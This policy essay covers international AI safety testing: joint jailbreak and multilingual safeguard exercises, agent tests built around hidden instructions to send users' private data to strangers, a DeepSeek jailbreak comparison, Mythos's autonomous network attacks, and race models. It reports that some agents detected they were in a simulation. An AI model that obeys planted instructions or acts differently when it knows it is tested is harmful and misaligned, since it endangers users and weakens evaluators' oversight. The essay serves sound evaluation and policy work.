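Test methods are in the middle group because the questions that reveal a dangerous ability may also show a criminal how to use it. Timing also matters, because a company has less to lose from the release of a test result once customers can try the model themselves.

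Thurnherr judges this by the interests of Britain and the United States, which puts other countries at a disadvantage. In April 2026, a finance ministry preparing for Mythos most needed the results that she would withhold. But she admits that her categories are broad and that some results are much more sensitive than others. An institute could do as Anthropic did with Mythos and tell other members how serious a danger was without explaining how to exploit it.

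The Canadian institute would share more with the network. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post in a series by the network's members, recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and the developer. It lists the network's members among those who could receive a documented jailbreak through a secure channel. It also recommends withholding many test questions from the public, because developers might train their next models on them, deliberately or not, and the scores would then mean little.

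Even harmless sharing has a drawback. Thurnherr warns of a "monoculture" in which every institute adopts the same methods and nobody notices a shared mistake. The network's first joint exercise showed the benefit of having several teams do the same job.

### One model and three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They wanted to compare their methods, so they used public tests, two of which were probably too easy. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results.

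| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, percentage correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension, score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The mathematics gap came mostly from unintended differences in how the teams ran the test. When they compared their code and the model's answers, they found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and used different rules for extracting the final answer from the text. A model can solve a problem correctly and get no credit if the limit cuts it off or the scoring program extracts the wrong part of the text. The standard version of this test has 1,319 problems, so Singapore's correction amounted to about 83 of them.

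The reading gap arose because Singapore and Britain chose to give the model basic instructions, while the Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent time improving their prompts. Neither approach is wrong, since a determined attacker would work on the prompts as the Americans did and most ordinary users would not. But a minister who heard 73 from one ally and 83 from another might reasonably suspect that one of them was careless or lying.

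The three teams found the causes within weeks because they met weekly and showed each other everything. They could share this freely because anyone may download Llama. If the US institute and a foreign one got different scores on an unreleased model, they might not be able to exchange the records needed to find out why.

### Ten languages, then agents

The next exercise, in February 2025, tested whether model safeguards work outside English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its judgments.

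Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in other languages but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Kiswahili, Malay, Telugu and some others, a model might begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions anyway, which a quick check could mistake for a refusal. Most of the results came from a single run with few human reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little. Vij and colleagues also did not disclose which model did better. A ministry choosing between the two models would have to run the tests itself, though the prompts are public.

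*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest exercise, which tested agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Hindi for the first time. Some tasks were open requests for help with fraud. Others were innocent, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger.

Depending on the language, one unnamed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the other passed 14% to 35%. Agents failed a task if they did something harmful, but also if they refused an innocent request or could not work the tools. In English, they failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation.

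The AI judges were also unreliable. They disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time on average and were usually more lenient. One task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed it as harmless. Reading thousands of transcripts takes weeks, so an institute with few staff will be tempted to have a model grade them, but in this case the model would have missed a good deal.

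Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran a separate set of cybersecurity tests on two open models, giving each model ten attempts at every task. In one group of 79 tasks, one model had mixed results on 45, solving them on some attempts but not others, and the other had mixed results on 39. Repeated attempts matter because a hacker can keep trying. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

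The testers also varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt the model they call E and had little effect on F. UK AISI's short summary, *International joint testing exercise*, swaps the two models. The error is minor, but it would have misled an official who read only the summary.

The United States helped lead the 2024 exercise but is not listed as a participant in the two later ones, though the cybersecurity testers used software that its institute had published.

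### The American test of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 the US institute published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, alongside four from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the testers did not need the company's permission. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all the performance tests and solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks.

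When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find. The institute also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did, and that one American model cost 35% less to use for similar performance.

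The institute had a stake in these answers. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports and whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The American developers in the comparison also supply the institute with unreleased models. The Canadian post recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with a model's developer, and a government testing its rival's products should disclose at least as much.

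Eric Hartford, an open-source developer, complained that the institute had treated ordinary weaknesses as a security scare. He pointed out that it had found no hidden malicious code, and that a downloaded model running on a user's own computer need not send anything to China. He was right to separate these risks, because a hospital that runs the model itself can avoid sending records to a Chinese company but would still have a model that is easy to trick.

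There is good reason to believe the DeepSeek figure. Anyone with enough hardware can download the same models and try a known jailbreak on them, so DeepSeek's defenders could easily have exposed a false result. The gap between 94% and 8% is also far too large to be luck. In the Canadian post's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions. An error of that size would barely change DeepSeek's result, though another jailbreak might produce a different gap.

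Some of the other findings are harder to check. The institute used private tests, built with universities and other US agencies, that outsiders cannot rerun. The cost comparison depends on that month's prices and the choice of American model. The result on Chinese narratives depends on who wrote the questions and decided which answers were misleading. An Indonesian ministry could accept the jailbreak result, write its own questions about politics and compare prices for the work it needs done.

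It could do none of this if a Chinese institute claimed that an unreleased American model was unsafe. The United States could deny the claim, and no outsider could download the model to check.

### Ten members or 193

The network's small size has helped it move quickly. Its members were testing Llama together about five months after the Seoul Statement, and the people in the meetings could read each other's code. All 193 UN members might have needed much longer just to agree on how to score a mathematics test. The UN Panel is not allowed to run such tests.

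Most governments do not belong to the network. Its members represent 35 states, counting all 27 countries of the European Union. That leaves 158 states outside, including China, India and Brazil. Kenya is the only African member. Governments outside the network can read the guidance and use the published tests, but they cannot choose what to test next or question the people who did the testing.

Opening the network to every state would probably not give new members access to the most sensitive results. Thurnherr notes that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and Britain and the United States already have reasons to withhold results from eight partners. They would presumably share less with 192 other governments. A wider group could still take part in exercises on open-weight models, where little needs to be kept secret.

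New members would also bring language skills that the present ones lack. The institutes chose languages partly by what their own people could speak. They included Telugu and Farsi, but neither of the two later exercises covered Arabic or Bengali, each of which has more than 200 million speakers.

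## How a state with few experts can judge a claim about a frontier model

Governments outside the network hear about a new frontier model mostly from parties with a stake in it, such as its developer, rival companies and the developer's home government. A finance ministry with no testers cannot settle a technical dispute among them, but it still has to decide whether to spend money on defences. To decide sensibly, it needs to know what each party wants and which of their claims someone else can check.

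### Cheap talk and proof

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed advice that the listener cannot check. The speaker knows a fact, the listener makes a decision that affects both, and what the speaker says affects them only through that decision. Crawford and Sobel found that the speaker can convey more when their interests are closer, and nothing when those interests are too far apart.

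Suppose the danger from a model runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and a ministry wants its response to match the true level. The developer sells security services, so it wants a response 10 points higher than the true level. The ministry cannot believe exact figures from the developer, because if it did, the developer would add 10 to each. In the standard version of the theory, the developer can credibly say only whether the danger is below or above 30. The ministry then responds at the middle of the range, 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A developer that knows the danger is 20 wants a response of 30, and it truthfully says "low" because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. If the developer wanted to add 25 points or more, the ministry could learn nothing from its claims.

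In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached a more hopeful result about claims that a seller can easily prove. For example, four developers might have model safeguards that score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a reliable test. Buyers know the four scores but not which belongs to whom. If every developer stays silent, buyers assume each has the average score, 60, so the developer with 90 publishes its score. The average of the rest is now 50, so the developer with 70 publishes too, and then the one with 50 does the same. The last developer gains nothing by staying silent, because buyers can work out that its score is 30.

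A developer's silence about a result is strong evidence that the result is bad only if buyers know that the developer has it and could publish it easily and safely. Anthropic and OpenAI had a security reason to hide how they attacked current encryption, so their silence about the method is weak evidence of how serious the weakness is. A developer that publishes safety scores for English but not for Kiswahili has no such reason, although it may never have run the Kiswahili test. A ministry can find out by asking for that score in writing. If the developer has the score and refuses to share it, the ministry should assume that it is bad.

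### Adding up the evidence

This example uses invented numbers, but the method works with any others. A ministry knows equally little about each of 1,000 new models and believes that 300 of them, or 30%, could break into a typical bank's network.

Suppose developers would claim a frightening ability 95% of the time if their model had it, and 50% of the time if it did not, because such claims attract attention. Out of 300 models with the ability and 700 without it, a ministry would hear the claim about 285 that have it and 350 that lack it. The claim should therefore raise the ministry's belief that a model has the ability from 30% to 285 out of 635, or about 45%.

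An independent tester then examines those 635 models. It finds the ability in 90% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that do not, which makes about 257 correct reports and 35 false ones. If the tester also reports the ability, the probability that a model has it rises to 257 out of 292, or about 88%. If the tester does not find it, the probability falls to about 8%.

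A tester that only reruns the developer's own tests will usually repeat the developer's mistakes, so its report adds little information. If it confirmed 99% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones, its confirmation would raise the ministry's confidence in a claim only from 45% to 46%.

A developer's interests can also make its word more convincing. Suppose a developer that fears regulation would admit a dangerous ability only 40% of the time when its model has one, and would falsely claim one only 1% of the time when it doesn't. Its admission would then raise a state's estimate of the chance that the model has the ability from 30% to 94%, before anyone had tested it.

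Nobody knows these percentages for a real company. But to estimate them, a ministry has to consider how likely the company would be to make the same claim if it were false, which is easy to forget when the claim is alarming.

How sure the ministry needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If updating old software costs $2 million and would prevent $20 million in losses from an attack by such a model, the update is worthwhile as long as the ministry thinks the claim is more than 10% likely to be true. The ministry should start the update before anyone has tested the claim. If shutting the payment system for a week costs $12 million and would prevent the same loss, the likelihood has to exceed 60%, so the ministry should wait for the independent tester.

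### Three sources on Mythos

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. The company also claimed that the model had, without human help, found a 17-year-old flaw in a related system, FreeBSD, and written a working attack on it.

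The announcement brought Anthropic publicity while investors were offering it money, but the company also gave up sales by keeping the model off the market. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" but thought the people panicking about its implications were right.

Britain's AI Security Institute had its own access to the model and used its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on another simulation, which included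 industrial control systems.

These results strongly support the claim that Mythos was unusually dangerous, but the institute was careful not to overstate them. It had given the model access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

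The institute did not check whether Mythos had found thousands of flaws. The best public evidence for that comes from the software's maintainers, who publish notices when they fix a flaw and usually credit the finder. Anyone can count these notices, but the count lags behind the discoveries because finders keep a flaw secret until there is a fix.

Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of Mythos. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version beat the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on the company network could be luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also beat the company network in three of ten attempts, so Anthropic was soon not the only company with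 a model that could do this.

In February the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months on ordinary software tasks. The agreement is stronger evidence because the tasks were different. Both estimates rest on few models and few long tasks, but at anything close to that speed, a ministry should treat a year-old test as out of date.

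A test by Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, seemed to contradict Anthropic. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight smaller models the piece of FreeBSD code that contained the famous flaw, along with some background. All eight found it, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge for use). *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Schneier and the commentators Gary Marcus and Cal Newport among those who cited the test.

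Fort had told the small models where to look, while Mythos had searched for itself. A reader in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the small models' task to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw" instead of finding it in a haystack. None of the small models proposed Mythos's method of fitting the attack into the limited space available, although several suggested alternatives that Fort did not test. Only one of the eight fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort said the test did not show that open models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw on their own.

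The models also raised false alarms. After a critic tried one of them on the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They reported a flaw in the broken code in all 18 runs, but also in the repaired code in 12 of 18. If one piece of code in 100 had a flaw and the models raised alarms at the same rates, they would raise about 67 alarms, of which only one would be real. A tool whose alarms are nearly all false would be little help to a ministry with two programmers, though ordinary code may cause fewer false alarms than code that once contained a flaw.

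Fort then tried the harder task with a simple program, described in *System Over Model*, that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model and makes the model review its own findings several times. The program found the original flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and false alarms on the repaired code fell to one in 18, though the set of models was partly different. It also scanned about 35,000 FreeBSD files and reported hundreds of possible flaws. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 most promising, and some were real, including at least one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The model use cost less than $100 in total, not counting the experts' time. The program would probably have missed most of the flaws that AISLE's full system had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

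An outsider, clearbluejar, repeated part of this work with two open-weight models and reported the results in *System Over Model, Tested*. Both models seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first, but a rerun put that result in doubt. Small models' results vary so much between runs that a single run is weak evidence of whether a model can find a flaw.

Fort has interests too. AISLE promotes its own system as a rival on a page headed *"Mythos" at Home*, and notes there that it and Anthropic each received credit for three FreeBSD flaws in the same release cycle. But Fort published the models' full answers, so readers could check them, and one reader's check led to an important correction within days.

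Taken literally, the three accounts are compatible. Mythos could do the whole job alone, it could defeat a weak network, and much cheaper models could do parts of the job with expert help. All three support the same decision for a finance ministry, which is to fix its old software now. Restricting Mythos would not protect its banks for long, because attackers could already do some of this with models that anyone can download.

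### A procedure for a ministry

A ministry can ask the same six questions about almost any claim. Suppose a developer offers Ghana's health ministry an advice line in Twi, a widely spoken Ghanaian language, and says its model gives safe answers 99% of the time.

1. What exactly is the claim? The ministry should write down which version of the model it covers, which questions the developer asked, in what language, and what counted as safe. Fort does this well when he splits AI hacking into separate jobs, such as searching a codebase, spotting a flaw, ruling out false alarms and building an attack. A company can be right about one job and wrong about another.

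2. Who gains if the ministry believes it? The developer wants the contract, and a rival who calls the model unsafe may want it too.

3. Who had access, and to what? An outside tester may have used an older version, or one that the developer had prepared specially. The new version of Mythos gave the British institute noticeably different results under the same name.

4. Is there a second source with its own evidence? Ten newspaper articles about one company announcement count as one source. Two institutes with different tests count as two, even if their scores differ, as scores did in the network's own joint tests for quite innocent reasons.

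5. What can the ministry test itself? Here it can ask the developer for a trial and have nurses who speak Twi write 300 questions. If the claim holds for Twi, about three answers should be unsafe. Fifteen unsafe answers would almost certainly refute it. If all 300 are safe, the true rate of unsafe answers is probably below 1%. With only 30 questions and no unsafe answers, it could still be as high as 10%.

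6. Does the claim matter here? Most advice-line callers may ask about malaria and pregnancy, and a test full of questions about American insurance would tell the ministry little.

The ministry cannot try a model like Mythos, so at the fifth step it can instead run an open-weight model on its own software and treat the result as the least that an attacker could do. Fort's scanner is free, and running the model on the ministry's own computers would avoid sending the tax software's code to a foreign company. But Fort wrote its instructions for flaws in C and C++ code, so someone would have to adapt them for other languages and then review the alarms.

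Foreign experts are least able to do the sixth step. The British institute found that Mythos could defeat small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them. Only the Ghanaian government can find out how many of its hospitals have such networks. To do that, it needs a list of the hospitals' computers and when each was last updated more than it needs an AI researcher.

### Where to get help

Few ministries can do all this alone, and each kind of helper is good at something different.

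| Source of help | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small national unit | Questioning sellers, testing in local languages and checking the country's own systems | Rarely sees unreleased models and can lose its skills when one person leaves |
| Shared regional institute | Sharing specialists, computing power and test questions | Members must agree on priorities and on who sees the results |
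| An ally's testing institute | Learning about unreleased models | The ally chooses what to share and depends on developers for access |
| Independent evaluators | Giving a second opinion that any government can read | They usually need the developer's permission to test unreleased models |

A unit of five people could not have built the British institute's simulated network, but it could have read the results, noticed that nobody was defending the network, and explained this to a minister the same afternoon. The advocacy group Encode Justice (2025) wanted rich countries to help poorer ones set up full testing institutes, starting with a study of the obstacles. Setting up those institutes would take years, and a country can hire a five-person unit sooner.

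Sharing specialists makes more sense when their skills are rare. Ten small countries that each paid for two specialists could staff a joint institute of 20, with people who understood banking software, biology and several languages. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) has agreed to set up a commission to advise its members on AI policy, according to Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026). The commission could tell member governments which tests they might share, though as an advisory body it would not run the tests itself.

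A state with few experts can also turn to an ally, which may know far more. Britain is an obvious choice because it has early access to models and still publishes results. But that access may not be secure. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and of independent checks on safety claims. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when the AI Security Institute and a company disagree about safety. A country that relied on Britain would be exposed to the same weaknesses.

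Independent evaluators such as METR can offer a second opinion that any government can read. Britain's AI Security Institute has compared its results with METR's, and a ministry can do the same without speaking to either organization. But those results measure software engineering, so the ministry can't use them to judge how a model handles a language such as Twi.

Unless a law requires access, even an independent evaluator has to agree terms with a developer before testing its unreleased models. A ministry should read those terms along with the findings. If the company can remove details before publication, a bank may not learn what it needs to fix. If the company can delay publication, even a few months matters when abilities double in less than five months.

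### The Bridgetown summit

Small states presented their own demands at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN held on 23 November 2026. More than 250 delegates came from governments, companies, testing institutes, universities and civil society, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told them that a country unable to understand and govern AI systems cannot protect its people.

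Three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, had said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. An accurate warning about a model like Mythos would not help much in a country where nobody has the job of acting on it.

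Guterres asked governments to create a framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to put all this into practice. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. Gill had stressed that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

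Reports differ on how soon Guterres expected the framework. Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) quotes him asking governments to develop it "within the next year", but allAfrica quotes him asking them to "begin discussions". Governments could begin discussions without completing a framework, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

Mottley went further than Guterres. An interviewer asked her whether an AI company should pay for the damage if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether the government needed a "kill switch" to shut off the company's models in a crisis. She said yes to both and argued that the power to stop should be "a condition of the sale". A buyer could already write such a clause into a contract. It would protect Barbados from a faulty model that its own hospitals or banks were using, but not from a criminal abroad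 using the same model against them. The government would also need someone able to judge when to use the switch.

The delegates issued a Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants proposed regional pools of the processors that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. This may be the day's most practical idea for a testing unit, because large open-weight models need expensive hardware that a small country would not use between tests.

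The summit produced requests more than commitments. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, and no government has to act on the call. In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He suggested making its principles a condition for selling in a market. Barbados would find such a condition hard to enforce alone, because a developer could easily give up such a small market.

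Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building is meant for all kinds of AI capacity, so testing would get only part of its $3 billion target. Divided equally among 120 countries, the full amount would be $25 million each, enough to run a small testing unit for years. At the closing press conference, Guterres attributed the proposal to the General Assembly, but Verum Signal, a fact-checking site, pointed out that he had made it to the Assembly himself. A finance minister should therefore not count on the money for next year's budget.

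### Depending on the evaluator

A government that stops relying on a company's word may end up relying just as heavily on an evaluator's or an ally's. The new source may be more honest, but a government that cannot question its findings is still taking them on trust.

Allies also have their own needs. In late April an American official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120, The Next Web reported. One reason was the risk of misuse, and another was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without making the model worse for the US government. Even an ally with excellent relations with Washington could have been left waiting for access.

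A state that helps another evaluate AI can also influence which risks it looks for. A speaker at a UN meeting, recorded on UN Transcripts, warned that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", because those with the most computing power have more influence over which risks and languages anyone measures. If Britain trains a Kenyan official, lends her its tests and pays for her computers, she will probably become good at measuring what worries Britain. Her skills would still be valuable, since hackers threaten both countries, but there may be nobody to check an advice line in Kiswahili.

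In the climate talks, other delegations could check the work of the small islands' advisers. Governments can't check an evaluator's work in the same way if the evaluator has signed a secrecy agreement with a developer. If METR and the British institute both reported that an unreleased model was safe, a foreign ministry could compare their methods, but both would have examined a model that the developer chose to show them.

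Governments can limit the risk by setting conditions when they accept help. They can ask evaluators to disclose who pays them, what a developer made them remove, and whether the developer can end their access. When a ministry pays for a test, it can insist on keeping the questions, the model's answers and the scoring rules, so that a local university or another evaluator can repeat the work. Governments can also choose advisers whose interests differ. If an American institute and a Chinese one reported the same weakness in the same model, a government would have more reason to believe it than if institutes from two close allies did.

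All this requires at least one person in the ministry who can read a technical report and is free to disagree with it. If a donor pays that person's salary, the ministry should find the money to take it over before the grant ends.

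## Whether informing rivals makes an AI race safer

Economists and political scientists who have modelled AI races find that the effect of informing rivals depends on what the rivals learn, how close they are in the race and whether they can make a deal. People who want an international body for AI often assume that rivals who know more about each other will be more careful. But two governments or companies racing to build the next model may use knowledge of what a frontier model can do to decide how fast to go, whereas a finance ministry would probably use it to protect its banks.

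### How ignorance can cause wars and haste

The case for informing rivals starts with *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which points out that fighting harms both sides, so two rational governments should be able to find a deal that both prefer. Suppose they are dividing $100, and a war would give it all to the winner but cost each side $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from war, and no split can satisfy both.

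The governments could compare what they know, but each has reasons to bluff or keep quiet. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. Russia would not have believed them if they had boasted about this, and explaining their plan of attack would have ruined it. Japan attacked and won. An outsider with no reason to bluff might have been more convincing. It could also have shared its conclusion without revealing the evidence, as the IAEA does with intelligence that states are reluctant to share openly.

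Mistakes about a rival's progress can also make countries rush. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recalls that the United States built the atomic bomb partly for fear that Germany would get there first. Albert Einstein later wrote that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States, which had 40 intercontinental missiles, had learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

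But the Americans went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so discovering that they were far ahead did not slow them down. Fearon also knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chances of winning a war because the other side refused to back down. Governments may learn less from new information than the theory assumes.

Fearon describes another cause of war that better information cannot remove. A declining state may attack a rising one even when both agree on who is stronger, because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligent AI. An accurate report that a rival was about to pull far ahead would not reduce that risk and might prompt the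 attack.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a simple model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, a number that measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not work as intended, everyone suffers a disaster.

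A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage Δ, its safety *s* and the enmity *e*. To win, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth almost *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard therefore holds back as long as

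*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety that still lets it win, which is Δ/*e*, capped at 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.8, its safety is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. The laggard could then win only by cutting its own safety below 0.05, which would give it an expected payoff below 0.05. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − 0.8) × 0.25 = 0.05, so it has no reason to make the cut. If the lead were 0.6, the leader could choose a safety of 0.75.

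Armstrong and colleagues compared this with two cases in which teams know less. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. With two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

When teams do not even know their own capabilities, both choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has an even chance of winning. Suppose every capability from 0 to a maximum of µ is equally likely. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by half the size of the cut. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(2*e*), again capped at 1.

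Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.8. A higher µ means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Highest possible capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 3 | 0% | 12% | 24% |

The danger comes from close races when capabilities are public, even between two strong teams, and from weak winners when capabilities are private. A weak team can win only if its rival is also weak. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so publishing capabilities goes from slightly helpful to harmful. Adding competitors also makes close races more common. When µ is 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 35% to 60%.

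Armstrong and colleagues concluded that "we'd be better off not knowing". But an informing body cannot put rivals in the safest column of the table, because a frontier developer already knows a good deal about its own abilities. The body can only move them from the third column to the fourth, which sometimes reduces the risk.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of this model but allowed the weaker side to win by luck. They call the importance of a small lead "decisiveness", or *m*. If one state's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is

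1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)).

With a score advantage of 0.2, the stronger state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. If *m* is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning whatever its score, so neither has any reason to cut corners. In the limit as *m* grows, the state with the better score always wins, as in the earlier model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that disclosure can make a race safer or more dangerous. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close. In their model, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, publishing capabilities made the race safer when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. Publishing is safer at a low *m* because luck then matters more to who wins, so an evenly matched state gains less by cutting corners.

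The paper illustrates this with four historical cases. The missile race was dangerous because the United States wrongly thought it was far behind. Most states that know they are far behind in nuclear weapons do not race. Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly showed the Americans in October 1957 that the Soviets were just ahead, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons secretly and set off no race. These are illustrations chosen to fit the theory, though, and South Africa's neighbours might not have been able to race even if they had known.

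It is hard to say where AI belongs on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and researchers know what extra effort will achieve. Training a larger version of a model that already works seems to fit that description. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the first version of Mythos on one of Britain's simulated networks, so a small lead does not seem to give much lasting advantage. Nobody has measured *m* for AI, and a body that relied on a guess when deciding what to publish could easily choose the wrong policy.

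### Races that go on, and rivals that can agree

In both models the race happens once, somebody wins, and capability is fixed beforehand. Real developers release one AI model after another and can respond to bad news by buying more chips. Losers can also cause accidents. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the outcome, the race became more dangerous regardless of how much the rivals knew. A larger gap between rivals may not always help, since related work they cite by Stafford and colleagues found that it came with more risk when enmity was high.

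The most important omission is any way for the rivals to make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues admit in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each might slow down if it could be sure that the other would too.

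A firm can speed up secretly and reveal its progress only when it deploys a model. Suppose its rival keeps pace with safety research, which moves at half the firms' top speed, and the firm can hide its speed-up for six months. By the time the rival notices, the firm has a lead worth three months of work at full speed.

Fudenberg and Koh found that firms cannot sustain restraint when the danger is low but can when it is high, even if they see each other's progress only after a long delay. At levels in between, restraint lasts only if each firm can see the other's progress soon enough, in the version of the model where the danger has an upper limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by using outside evaluators, such as METR, inside the companies. The firms may still race even then, because a firm that expects its rival to race may do best to race too.

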